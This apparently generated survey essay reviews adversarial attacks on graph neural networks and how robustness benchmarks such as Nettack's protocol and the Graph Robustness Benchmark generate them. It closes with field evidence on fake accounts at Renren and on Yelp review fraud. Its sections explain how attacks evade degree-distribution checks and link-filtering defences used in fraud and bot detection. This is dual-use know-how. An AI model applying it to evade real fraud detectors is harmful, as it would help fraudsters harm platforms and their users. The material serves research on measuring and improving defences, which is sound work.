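# Generated and realistic attacks in robustness benchmarks for graph learning

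## Graph models, attacks on them and robustness scores

Graph learning is machine learning on graphs, which represent things and the connections between them, such as accounts and their followers, customers and the payments between them, or papers and their citations. Banks, platforms and security firms use it to find fraud, social bots (automated accounts that pose as people) and malicious software. In each of these uses, somebody gains when the model is wrong. A robustness benchmark is a fixed set of datasets, attacks and a scoring method that measures how well a model performs when somebody alters the graph to cause errors. Most benchmarks use generated attacks, which a researcher's algorithm computes. A few datasets contain recorded attacks by real adversaries or by a human red team (people who attack a system to test it). How well generated attacks predict the damage real adversaries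 would do depends on the details of the test, which are hard to follow without knowing what the model computes.

### What a graph neural network computes

A graph consists of nodes and links. Its adjacency matrix $A$ has an entry $A_{uv}$ that is 1 if nodes $u$ and $v$ share a link and 0 otherwise, and a second matrix $X$ holds the features of each node in one row. Cora-ML, a citation graph used throughout this literature, has 2,810 papers as nodes and 7,981 links in the version attacked in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018). A paper's features record which words occur in it, and its class is its topic. In node classification, the model is given the classes of some nodes and has to infer the rest. In that experiment it was given the classes of a fifth of the nodes, and half of these were used only to decide when to stop training.

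A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node from its own features and those of the nodes it is linked to. The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, in which one layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat{A} = D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,D^{-1/2}.$$

Here $H^{(0)} = X$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so that its own features count as well as its neighbours'. $D$ holds the number of links of each node, including the self-link, and dividing by it turns a sum over neighbours into a kind of weighted average. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. A GCN with two such layers also draws on neighbours of neighbours. Using information from other nodes makes the model accurate but also vulnerable.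 Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* that an attacker can change the prediction for a node without touching that node's features or links.

In a toy model, every node has a score of +1 or −1, and the prediction for a node is the sign of the sum of its own score and its neighbours' scores. (Averaging the scores would give the same sign.) A node that scores +1 and has one neighbour at +1 and one at −1 has a total of +1, so its prediction is positive. Adding a link to a −1 node brings the total to 0, a tie, which counts here as no change. Adding a second brings it to −1 and flips the prediction. If a node also scores +1 but has fifteen neighbours at +1 and five at −1, its total is 1 + 15 − 5 = 11, so the attacker needs to add twelve such links to flip the prediction.

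Deleting a link to a +1 neighbour lowers the total by one, as does adding a −1 neighbour, so any mixture of the two requires the same number of changes. A node is protected by its surplus of agreeing neighbours, not by its number of neighbours (its degree) alone. For example, a +1 node with ten neighbours on each side has a total of +1, so two changes are enough to flip its classification, as with the first node. A node of high degree has room for a larger surplus, and such nodes do tend to be harder to attack in practice.

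### The attack as an optimisation problem

For a real GNN nobody can read the cheapest attack off the page like this, and so researchers state it as an optimisation problem. In the form that Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, use, with the notation slightly changed, the attacker looks for an altered adjacency matrix $A'$ that solves

$$\max_{A'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(A',X),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|A'-A\|_0 \le 2\Delta .$$

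Here $f_\theta$ is the victim model with trained weights $\theta$, $y$ denotes the correct classes, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the predictions get worse. The term $\|A'-A\|_0$ counts the entries that differ between $A'$ and $A$. The budget $\Delta$ is the largest number of links the attacker may add or remove, and the factor 2 appears because an undirected link occupies two entries of the matrix. When the attacker may also alter features, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) counts feature and link changes against a single budget.

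Links are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot make the small continuous adjustments that work on images. The attacker must instead choose which links to add or remove, and there are too many combinations to try them all, so every practical attack is an approximate search. Cora-ML, for example, has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, and nearly eight trillion ways of changing just two of those pairs.

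The formula as it stands describes evasion, in which the attacker changes the graph after training and $\theta$ stays fixed. In poisoning the change comes before training, so the weights themselves depend on it:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A',X),\,y\big).$$

In a poisoning attack, the attacker has to anticipate how the model will learn from the altered graph, which is a nested optimisation problem. Poisoning matters on graphs because, in a transductive evaluation, the test nodes are already in the graph during training, without their class labels. An attacker who alters the surroundings of a test node therefore also alters the training data. In an inductive evaluation, the model does not see the test nodes until testing, so evasion is the more natural case.

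The attacks described so far, which rewire existing nodes, are modification attacks. In an injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes with their own features and links and leaves the existing nodes as they are. For example, an attacker could successfully attack the first toy node by linking two new accounts scoring −1 to it. Injection attacks need a different budget from modification attacks. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) caps the number of new nodes, the number of links each may have and the range of their feature values. Both types of attack can be local, aimed at one chosen node with its own budget, or global, aimed at the whole test set with one shared budget. Papers often call local attacks targeted.

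Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows, since evaluating the loss takes some access to the model or a substitute for it. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the trained weights. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and trains a surrogate model on which to compute the attack. Applying the result to the victim model makes it a transfer attack. A black-box attacker does not know the model. Papers use "grey-box" and "black-box" inconsistently enough to cause real confusion. Ngo and colleagues assume that a black-box attacker lacks the labels too, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) likewise excludes from the black-box class any attack that needs training labels. Zheng and colleagues' black-box attacker, however, sees the whole graph and the training labels, and may also query the model a limited number of times. Robustness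 to "black-box" attacks in their benchmark is therefore robustness to something close to Ngo and colleagues' grey-box attacker. A threat model is a full statement of what the attacker can change, knows and wants, and it is safer to rely on than these labels.

### Generated attacks that recur

Nettack, from the 2018 paper by Zügner and colleagues, attacks one node at a time. It removes the nonlinear function from a two-layer GCN, which leaves a surrogate of the form $\hat{A}^2XW$ that is quick to update after a single change. For each permitted link or feature change, it computes how far the target node would move from its old class towards the closest other class. It makes the best change and repeats until it reaches the limit on changes. Two statistical checks reject changes that would noticeably distort the graph's degree distribution or combine words that do not normally occur together.

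The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), from *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018), trains an ordinary GCN as its surrogate. It computes the gradient of the target node's loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix and changes the link with the largest gradient, skipping links that are already in the state the gradient indicates. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats the process. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe FGA as a single-step attack that flips links using one gradient, so two papers that both report FGA may have used different algorithms.

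Metattack, from the 2019 paper by Zügner and Günnemann, is a global poisoning attack. It treats the graph as a setting of the training procedure and differentiates through training to find how changing each link would affect the loss after training. It then changes one link at a time, choosing the most damaging change at each step. Since the attacker lacks the test labels, one version of the algorithm uses a model's predictions in their place.

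*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adapted projected gradient descent (PGD) to graphs. The method gives every possible link change a probability between 0 and 1, which makes gradient steps possible. After each step, a projection subtracts the same amount from all the probabilities, if necessary, and clips them to this range so that their sum stays within the budget. Finally, the algorithm draws several random graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging one within the budget.

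PGD has to store a probability for every pair of nodes, which takes too much memory on a large graph. For a citation graph of 169,000 papers, the full matrix takes about 115 gigabytes, while a list of the existing links takes 23 megabytes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) proposes PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), which works on a random block of pairs at a time. After each step, it keeps the promising pairs and replaces the others with new random ones. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses the same technique to apply PGD-style poisoning to larger graphs.

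### Defences that recur

Some defences clean the graph before or during training. Jaccard-GCN, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, rests on the observation that attacks mostly add links, and mostly between nodes with little in common. It deletes every link whose two ends have a Jaccard similarity below a threshold. For papers with word features, this similarity is the number of words that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one:

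$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}.$$

SVD-GCN uses a singular value decomposition to split the adjacency matrix into components ordered by size. Nettack's changes fall mainly among the small components, as *DeepRobust* (2020) and *DefenseVGAE* (2020) both note, so SVD-GCN rebuilds the graph from only the largest ones. ProGNN learns a cleaned graph together with the classifier, alternating between updates to the GNN's weights and updates to the link weights. Penalties keep the learned graph close to the original, sparse, simple in structure (low-rank) and smooth, meaning that linked nodes have similar features.

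Other defences change how the model is trained. GRAND makes several copies of the data, randomly erases features in each, and mixes every node's features with those from neighbourhoods of increasing width. It passes all the copies through the same ordinary neural network and penalises disagreement between the predictions. Adversarial training, in the version of Xu and colleagues, alternates between two steps. The attack step finds link changes that raise the current model's loss, and the learning step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered graph.

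The remaining defences alter the aggregation itself, the step in which a node takes in its neighbours. GNNGuard compares the two ends of each link inside every layer, by the cosine similarity of their current representations, and filters out links between dissimilar nodes; it also smooths these judgements from one layer to the next. RobustGCN (also RGCN) represents a node by a Gaussian distribution where an ordinary GCN has a single point, and gives less weight to features with high variance. Soft-Median, from the same paper as PR-BCD, replaces the average over neighbours with one that favours neighbours near the middle. A neighbour at distance $c_v$ from the dimension-by-dimension median gets a weight proportional to

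$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{c_v}{T\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $T$ a temperature. A very high $T$ gives back the plain mean, and as $T$ approaches zero only the neighbour closest to the median counts.

Geisler and colleagues prove that an attacker must corrupt about half the inputs to push the Soft-Median arbitrarily far, but they say that this does not prove robustness to attack. The toy model shows why. When every score is +1 or −1, the median of an odd number of scores has the same sign as their sum, so using a median would have protected neither node. A median helps against a few inserted neighbours with extreme values but does little against enough ordinary-looking ones.

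Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard remove links between dissimilar nodes, so an attacker who knows this can add links between similar nodes instead. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence, called an adaptive attack, may succeed where a standard attack fails.

### Scores

The simplest score is accuracy under attack, or adversarial accuracy, which is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly on the altered graph. Papers on local attacks usually report a misclassification rate, the share of initially correct target nodes that the attack makes the model get wrong. A higher rate means a stronger attack. Ngo and colleagues define it this way, but Zügner and Günnemann use the same name for one minus accuracy, which also counts errors the model made before the attack. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test nodes correctly and an attack turns 80 of those into errors, with no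 other change. Accuracy under attack is 72%. The misclassification rate is 10% by the first definition, if all 800 were targets, and 28% by the second.

Neither figure means anything without the budget. With the two toy nodes as targets, each attacked separately, the misclassification rate is 0% at a budget of one change, 50% at any budget from two to eleven, and 100% at twelve. A benchmark that reports only one budget has picked one point on that staircase. Many papers also use the classification margin, the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other,

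$$M_v = g(v)_{y} - \max_{c\neq y} g(v)_c ,$$

which turns negative when the prediction is wrong and shows how close a correct one came. All these scores take for granted that the correct answer is the same after the attack as before.

### Strong attacks and feasible attacks

Whether an attack is as strong as it could be and whether a real attacker could carry it out are separate questions that are easily confused. The first depends on how close the search comes to the maximum in the optimisation problem. The second depends on whether a real attacker, with the knowledge they have, could produce the altered graphs that the constraint allows.

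A weak search for attacks makes a model look more robust than it is. As Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, the accuracy that survives an attack is only an upper bound on the accuracy that would survive the best attack within the same budget, and a stronger attack tightens that bound. (Lower bounds come from certificates, which are proofs that no attack within the budget can succeed.) The attack's loss function can contribute to the gap. Geisler and colleagues ran a global attack on PubMed, a citation graph of about 20,000 papers, with a budget of 1% of the links. They found that the usual cross-entropy loss directed much of that budget at nodes the model already misclassified, so the remaining accuracy partly reflects a wasteful attack. In the toy model, somebody who added two links at random to the first node might well pick a +1 neighbour and conclude that the node was safe.

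A better search for attacks cannot settle whether an attacker could carry them out. Zheng and colleagues observe that rewiring existing nodes is possible in theory but difficult in practice, because the attacker needs the authority to change them, and that creating new nodes is easier. A real adversary is also unlikely to know everything about the model and the data. For this reason Mujkanovic and colleagues grant that transfer attacks matter for security, although they argue for white-box attacks. Geisler and colleagues defend the white-box setting as a way for defenders to measure the worst case and test whether a defence works at all. It seems right for those purposes, but it does not show what a particular attacker could do. Suppose the person attacking the second toy node controls five fake accounts, can link each of them to it once and can change nothing else. The node's total then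 falls from 11 to 6 at worst and the prediction stands, even though an attack that could use twelve links would flip it every time.

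## How the standard benchmarks generate their attacks, and why

Most robustness scores for graph models come from versions of one procedure. A researcher takes a public graph, usually a citation graph, and hides the classes of the test nodes. They train a surrogate model, commonly a GCN, and make the link changes that most increase its errors, up to a set budget. They find these changes by scoring every permitted change or by following gradients. They then run the defended model on the altered graph, retraining it first if the attack is a poisoning attack, and count the errors. The researcher also chooses the budget, the target nodes and what the attacker knows, and these choices affect the score at least as much as the search does.

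### The Nettack protocol of 2018

Zügner and colleagues introduced Nettack with experiments that became a model for later work. They used two citation graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs. For each of five random splits, they trained the surrogate and picked 40 targets from the test nodes it classified correctly: the 10 with the largest classification margin, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 at random. The targets therefore over-represent nodes with very large or very small margins.

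Each target had a budget equal to its degree plus two, because nodes of high degree are harder to attack. This is generous, since it is enough to flip any node in the toy model. The best-protected node of degree $d$ scores +1 and has only +1 neighbours, so its total is $d+1$, and exactly $d+2$ changes bring it to −1. A real GCN also uses features and neighbours of neighbours, but near-total success under such a budget is less surprising than it looks.

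The protocol distinguishes the target from the nodes the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker changes the target's own links and features. In an influencer attack, the attacker can change only the links and features of other nodes, which in these experiments are five random neighbours of the target. The influencer attack is closer to one of the paper's motivating examples, a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for an account outside his control.

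After the direct attack and retraining, the share of Cora-ML targets that a GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. The same changes also worked on models quite unlike the surrogate. The accuracy of DeepWalk, which learns from random walks along the links and ignores node features, fell from 82% to 2%. Random changes at the target did more harm to the GCN than optimised changes at its neighbours. Its accuracy was 67% after the influencer attack and 61% after a crude baseline that linked the target to random nodes of other classes. The baseline also did more harm on Citeseer, where accuracy was 60% compared with 62% after the influencer attack, and on PolBlogs, where it was 36% compared with 86%.

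Zügner and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of the whole graph by default, which they defend as a way to analyse worst-case vulnerability. They also tested attackers who saw only the part of Cora-ML closest to the target. A direct attack still did considerable damage when the attacker saw 10% of the graph, while an influencer attack needed about 75%.

A budget alone does not stop an attack from producing an odd-looking graph, so Nettack also has to pass a test on the degree distribution. The test assumes that degrees follow a power law, $p(d)\propto d^{-\alpha}$, at least above some minimum degree. It fits $\alpha$ to the degrees $\mathcal{D}$ of the original graph, to the degrees $\mathcal{D}'$ of the altered graph, and to both sets pooled. With $l$ as the log-likelihood under each fit, the attack may only make changes that keep

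$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\,l(\mathcal{D}) + l(\mathcal{D}') - l(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}')\,\big] < 0.004 .$$

A value near zero means that two separate power laws describe the data hardly better than a single one. Because the altered graph is the original with a few links changed, $\Lambda$ starts at exactly zero and must rise to the threshold before the graph fails the test. The test is therefore easier to pass than it would be for two graphs whose degrees came independently from the same power law, which would fail 95% of the time.

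A similar rule limits changes to features. The attacker may add a word to a paper only if a random step from the paper's existing words is likely enough to reach it in a network linking words that occur together. Without this rule, Nettack added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks. The attack still succeeded under both constraints. Zügner and Günnemann kept the degree test for Metattack, and later work adopted it.

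### The KDD Cup contest of 2020

In 2020 the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, included a track on attacking and defending a citation graph of more than 600,000 papers. Its rules differed from the Nettack protocol. According to *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), attackers could inject at most 500 new nodes, could not modify existing ones, did not know the victim models, and attacked only after training. Zou and colleagues call injection more realistic because a citation record is hard to change after publication, whereas somebody can publish fake papers. Attacking after training, known as evasion, is also more practical for a contest because the organisers can test every attack against the same trained models, while poisoning requires them to retrain each model for each attack.

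Hundreds of teams entered, but the best attack lowered the models' weighted average accuracy by only 3.7%. A year later, Zou and colleagues published TDGIA, which lowered it by 8.08% while injecting nodes equal in number to 1% of the targets. TDGIA trains a surrogate model, picks out existing nodes whose position in the graph makes them vulnerable, links new nodes to them in batches, and then optimises the new nodes' features by gradient. The gap between the two results suggests that the strongest attack in any benchmark may be much weaker than the strongest possible.

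Zou and colleagues also consider models whose predictions do not depend on how the nodes are numbered. They prove that injection can change the predictions of any such model that uses the links. Only those that classify each node from its features alone are immune by construction. A perfect robustness score may therefore mean that a model makes little use of the graph.

### The rules of the Graph Robustness Benchmark

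The Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB) grew out of the contest, and its lead author had led the winning team. Zheng and colleagues designed it to correct three faults in earlier work. The earlier scenarios were vague or unrealistic about what attackers and defenders can do. Papers used different datasets, splits and constraints, so nobody could compare their results fairly. And most experiments used graphs of fewer than 10,000 nodes. Zheng and colleagues also say that many papers tested only the most basic models, so their results might not hold for other models.

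GRB is black-box, inductive and evasion-only. The defender trains on trusted data without seeing the test nodes, may use any method, and does not know which nodes or links the attacker will add. The inductive rule corrects a flaw in the contest, where the test nodes were present during training, so a defender could memorise the legitimate nodes and recognise the injected ones as new. Although GRB's attacks are black-box, the attacker sees the entire graph and every label except those of the test nodes.

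Under these rules, an attacker can either modify a set proportion of the links or inject nodes within limits on their number, links and feature values. Zheng and colleagues keep the modification scenario mainly to study how models behave.

The five datasets range from about 2,700 to 660,000 nodes. To set difficulty levels, Zheng and colleagues rank the nodes by degree, discard the top and bottom 5%, and split the rest into three equal parts. They then take 10% of the graph's nodes from each part for testing. "Easy" means easy for the attacker, so the easy targets are those with the fewest links.

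| Dataset | Nodes represent | Nodes | Links | Mean degree of easy / hard targets | Injected nodes per level | Links per injected node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grb-cora | papers | 2,680 | 5,148 | 1.5 / 5.2 | 20 | 20 |
| grb-citeseer | papers | 3,191 | 4,172 | 1.0 / 3.8 | 30 | 20 |
| grb-flickr | images | 89,250 | 449,878 | 5.0 / 11.0 | 200 | 100 |
| grb-reddit | online posts | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 29.2 / 151.0 | 500 | 200 |
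| grb-aminer | papers | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 2.0 / 13.3 | 500 | 100 |

The last two columns show how much attack strength varies between datasets. On grb-cora, 20 nodes with 20 links each provide 400 links for 268 easy targets, or about 1.5 per target, which is enough to double the average target's degree. On grb-reddit, the same calculation gives about 4.3 new links for a target that already has 29. A model's accuracy drops on the two graphs are therefore not directly comparable.

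Several of GRB's own assumptions remain unrealistic. GRB assumes that attackers can see the whole graph and the training labels, but few outsiders could see every node and link of a payment network or a social platform, let alone the labels. It also lets an injected node link to any target and have any feature values within the allowed range, even if no real paper or account could produce them.

### What GRB found

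Zheng and colleagues tested seven ordinary GNNs and several defences against seven modification attacks and five injection attacks. Their detailed tables cover the injection attacks. Every attack that needs a surrogate model uses a GCN, so these are transfer attacks, which matters when judging any particular defence.

Alongside defences designed for graphs, such as RobustGCN and GNNGuard, the benchmark includes two general techniques, layer normalisation and adversarial training. Layer normalisation, applied to the input features and after every graph layer except the last, rescales each node's features using their own mean and variance, so that extreme inputs have less effect. Adversarial training begins with a few rounds of normal training. It then repeatedly injects nodes using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves features in the direction that increases the loss, and trains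 the model to classify the original nodes correctly despite them.

The results on grb-aminer, the contest's graph, show what each technique contributes. GAT, the graph attention network, is an ordinary GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Model | No attack, all targets | TDGIA, all targets | TDGIA, easy targets | TDGIA, hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
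| GAT | 68.0 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 75.0 |
| GAT with layer normalisation | 68.5 | 59.7 | 43.9 | 75.2 |
| GAT with adversarial training | 67.9 | 67.7 | 59.5 | 75.8 |
| RobustGCN | 65.9 | 62.0 | 56.1 | 71.9 |
| RobustGCN with adversarial training | 65.8 | 63.6 | 56.8 | 72.4 |

Adversarial training recovered almost all the accuracy that GAT lost under attack, and lowered its accuracy on the unattacked graph by only 0.1 points. Layer normalisation gained about three points, but that may be noise, because the undefended GAT's accuracy varied by nearly seven points either way over ten repetitions of the attack. The evidence for layer normalisation is stronger on grb-reddit, where TDGIA reduced the accuracy of TAGCN, another GNN variant, from 91.0% to 78.8% on the easy targets. With layer normalisation, TAGCN's accuracy under the attack was 90.6%.

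Zheng and colleagues conclude that both techniques generally increase robustness and outperform the earlier dedicated defences. One clear exception is TAGCN on the same grb-reddit targets, where adversarial training lowered accuracy under TDGIA to 70.2%. The same model scored 92.6% against FGSM, the attack used in training, so the training apparently made it resistant to FGSM but not to TDGIA.

GRB may also overstate how well adversarial training works. On all five datasets, the attacks used in training inject exactly as many nodes as the test attacks do at each difficulty level, with the same limit on links and practically the same feature range. The defender is not supposed to know what the attacker will inject, yet it is trained on attacks of the right size. A defender facing a real adversary would have to guess that size.

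A score that stays stable under attack needs closer examination. On grb-cora, GAT with GNNGuard scored 65.67% both with no attack and under each of the five attacks in the table. RobustGCN with adversarial training was more accurate, scoring 86.1% on the unattacked graph and never falling below 84.4% on the full set of targets. GNNGuard's scores may have stayed the same because the model mostly stopped using links, though the table alone cannot confirm that explanation.

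The main score measures accuracy rather than the size of the drop, which partly prevents it from rewarding such a model too highly. To compute it, Zheng and colleagues sort a defence's results from worst to best and weight the $i$-th result in proportion to $1/i^2$. Each table includes five attacks and the unattacked graph, so the worst result gets about 67% of the weight. The models ranked differently on different datasets under this score, so Zheng and colleagues advise against judging a model's robustness without considering the graph. Changing the budget had little effect on the ranking.

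High-degree nodes also seem safe in the table for grb-aminer, where the undefended GAT lost 17.5 points on the easy targets and only 0.7 on the hard ones. In the Nettack experiments, however, only 5% of the targets with more than 100 links survived, compared with 0.3% of those with one to five. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the budget must explain part of the contrast, because high degree protects a node only if the attacker's budget does not grow with it. Nettack's budget grows with the target's degree, while GRB gives the attacker the same number of new links at every difficulty level.

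### What a defender can notice

GRB does not test whether an attack changes a graph's degree distribution. Zheng and colleagues left this out because they think such tests misjudge what a defender can see, particularly under poisoning. The comparison requires the original graph, so a defender without it cannot make the comparison, and one who has it can simply train on it. Images are different, because a person can recognise what a slightly altered photograph shows without seeing the original.

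This argument overlooks that a platform may well have last month's graph and still need this month's, which contains many legitimate new links as well as the attacker's. The platform can compare the two, although the distribution would have shifted somewhat even without an attack. But Zheng and colleagues also argue that, regardless of who holds the original graph, a defender who notices a changed distribution still does not know which links to remove. GNNGuard, by contrast, can act on a suspicious link without an earlier copy of the graph, because it checks whether the two nodes joined by the link are similar.

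The degree test also misses changes that are obvious at the target itself. *DeepInsight* (2021), a paper on detecting attacked nodes, found that Nettack tends to link its target to nodes of low degree, which raises the target's own degree and two other measures of its centrality. On the denser PolBlogs graph, Nettack tends instead to give the target more neighbours in common with other nodes. Under Nettack's budget, a target with two links can gain four more. This triples its degree, which somebody reviewing accounts one at a time would see, but it barely changes the degree distribution of the whole graph.

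Zheng and colleagues recommend judging from the defender's side whether an attack is noticeable, and tightening the constraints as defenders develop ways to detect attacks. For now, GRB uses only simple caps, which allow attacks that look conspicuous. An injected paper in grb-aminer can have 100 links, while the average paper has about nine, so checking the degree of new nodes might catch it. GRB does not claim that its attacks are unnoticeable, which is an improvement, but its scores do not show how many would get past a simple filter.

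### Why researchers generate attacks

Benchmarks presumably use generated attacks partly because data on real ones is scarce. Banks and platforms have little reason to publish the attacks they catch, and the attacks they miss are unlabelled. A generated attack needs only a public graph and a trained model. Treating the attack as an optimisation problem also gives researchers a ready method. They can produce an attack by computing a gradient with respect to the links, and can develop a new one for publication by improving the loss function.

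Much of this work has stayed on small graphs because of the computation that larger ones require. Zheng and colleagues list Nettack and Metattack among the attacks that do not scale. They also found that GNNGuard and SVD-GCN could not run on their large graphs, because both defences need calculations on large dense matrices. Attacks that do scale can still be slow. TDGIA took nearly two hours on the full set of grb-reddit targets, while random injection took ten seconds. These limits push researchers who want to test every well-known attack against every well-known defence towards small graphs such as Cora and Citeseer.

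Generated attacks also have a good scientific justification. The researcher has the same graph with and without the attack, so any difference in accuracy comes from the attack. Records of real attacks rarely allow this comparison, because nobody knows what the network would have looked like without the attack. Other researchers can also repeat the test exactly, run it on a new defence, or try it at several attack budgets. And a generated attack can probe a weakness before any real adversary has found it.

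This last advantage depends on a strong search, which a transferred attack may not provide. On grb-flickr, TDGIA raised the accuracy of an undefended GAT from 50.1% to 52.5%, while PGD lowered it to 42.9%. Both attacks were transferred from a GCN surrogate. GRB's experiments are well controlled but are a poor guide to the worst case.

### Current practice, and what papers call realistic

Recent papers still use the same procedure. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) presents a poisoning attack called MetaDist, which uses a GCN surrogate and changes one link at a time by the same method as Metattack in 2019, but with a better objective. The waste that Geisler and colleagues found in cross-entropy comes from its gradient, which has size $2(1-q)$ for a node to which the surrogate gives probability $q$ of the correct class. This is largest when $q$ is near zero and the node is already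 misclassified. An earlier alternative has a gradient of size $2q(1-q)$, which is largest at $q=0.5$, where the model is undecided. MetaDist also concentrates on undecided nodes, but with a stronger signal. It compares the surrogate's predictions with those of a second, "teacher" model, which takes one small training step each round to keep its guidance current. As in the older attacks, the attacker can add or remove any link in the graph, up to a limit.

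Peng and Xu call their grey-box setting "particularly realistic and challenging" and describe it as widely studied and practically relevant. Their attacker typically knows the victim model's architecture and training data, and lacks only the trained weights. They do not identify a real attacker with this knowledge and these powers when they describe the setting.

The degree test also remains in use. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) applies Nettack and Metattack to dividing a network into communities, and describes the attacks as keeping "the appearance of legitimate network data" because they pass that test. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues also uses attacks computed under a budget. A handful of papers cannot show how common the practice is, but it was still in use, including at a leading conference, years after Zheng and colleagues criticised it.

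In many of these papers, "realistic" means "more restricted than earlier work". *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) dismisses white-box and grey-box attacks as usually impractical for real adversaries. Its attacker has no labels and no access to the model's parameters, but still sees every link and feature in the graph. Removing the labels makes the attack harder, but the links and features are no easier for a real adversary to obtain.

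The claims also conflict. Zügner and colleagues called evasion unrealistic for transductive node classification because the model learns from the same graph that the attacker has altered. Zheng and colleagues considered evasion the most common case in practice, arguing that operators have already trained their models and deployed them in secret. Peng and Xu returned to poisoning and called it realistic. Each position could be right for some system, depending on how often its operator retrains the model and whether anyone checks the new data first.

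## Finding out what real attackers can do, know and want

Whether poisoning, evasion or injection is realistic depends on the system and on the people who attack it. A threat model based on evidence about both has to specify which nodes and links the attackers control, what they see, what each action requires, what feedback they get and when, and what they must still achieve after evading detection.

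Some well-known "real-world" attacks on machine learning show that a deployed system can fail, but not how someone with a motive would attack it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews a set of well-known attacks, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Academics carried out some of them without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. Others would not have served a real attacker's goals.

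### Which nodes and links the attacker controls

The best field evidence on fake accounts comes from Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users at the time, which gave researchers full access to its user data and server logs. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) used this access to test whether fake accounts, which researchers call Sybils, form tightly knit groups with few links to everybody else. SybilGuard, SybilLimit and related defences look for such groups, on the assumption that an attacker can freely link fake accounts to each other while strangers will mostly refuse their friend requests. These defences had worked on real social graphs into which researchers had inserted communities of fake accounts, but nobody had checked the assumption at scale on accounts created by real attackers.

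Yang and colleagues began with 1,000 fake and 1,000 normal accounts, which volunteers checked by hand. They used these accounts to build a detector, which Renren deployed in August 2010. By February 2011, Renren had used it to ban about 100,000 accounts. Renren also supplied data on about 560,000 other accounts that it had caught since 2008 with older methods.

Only 20% of these accounts were linked to another fake account. Those accounts formed 7,094 separate groups. The largest group had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links between them and 9.8 million to normal users, or about 73 outside links for every inside one. Outside links outnumbered inside links in every group, whereas the defences need the reverse. Yang and colleagues conclude that the defences are unlikely to work on such networks, although they did not run them on the Renren graph.

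Even the links between fake accounts seem to be mostly accidental. Yang and colleagues sorted each account's links by date for 1,000 accounts from the largest group. For all but a handful of accounts, the links to other fakes were scattered at random among the rest. An operator who linked accounts on purpose would probably have done so before approaching strangers. The likely explanation is that the commercial tools that send the requests look for popular users, which include successful fake accounts, and 80% of the fake accounts in the hand-checked sample accepted every request they received.

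The 631 accounts in the second-largest group had just over a million links to normal users, but these went to only 21,014 people. Each person therefore had about 50 of the fake accounts as friends on average, compared with about 1.5 in the largest group. The 631 accounts had few links to each other but seem to have pursued the same people. A defence could find this kind of coordination by looking for shared targets instead of tight groups.

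The study covered only accounts that had been caught, and the new detector may have been more likely to catch accounts that fit the pattern the study found. One of the detector's criteria is a low clustering coefficient, which measures how many of a user's friends are friends with each other. A fake account surrounded by a clique of other fakes would have a high coefficient and could go undetected. This bias affects only the 100,000 accounts that the new detector found, though the older methods may have had their own biases.

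The Renren study gives a fairly clear picture of what an operator of fake accounts controls. The operator can create accounts, fill in their profiles and request links. Links on Renren need the consent of both sides, and an outsider cannot add or delete a link between two other people. This rules out most modification attacks. Injection attacks are closer to what the operator can do, but they usually assume that every link request is accepted.

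In studies of review fraud, researchers derive the links from the reviews, so fraudsters don't create them directly. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds a graph from 45,954 Yelp reviews, 14.5% of which Yelp had filtered out as spam. It links two reviews if the same user wrote both, if both gave the same product the same star rating, or if both reviewed the same product in the same month. For a filtered review, 90% of the neighbours by the same user were also filtered, compared with only 5% of the neighbours with the same product and rating and 5% of those with the same product and month. Dou and colleagues interpret the low figures as camouflage, in which fraudsters surround themselves with legitimate reviews.

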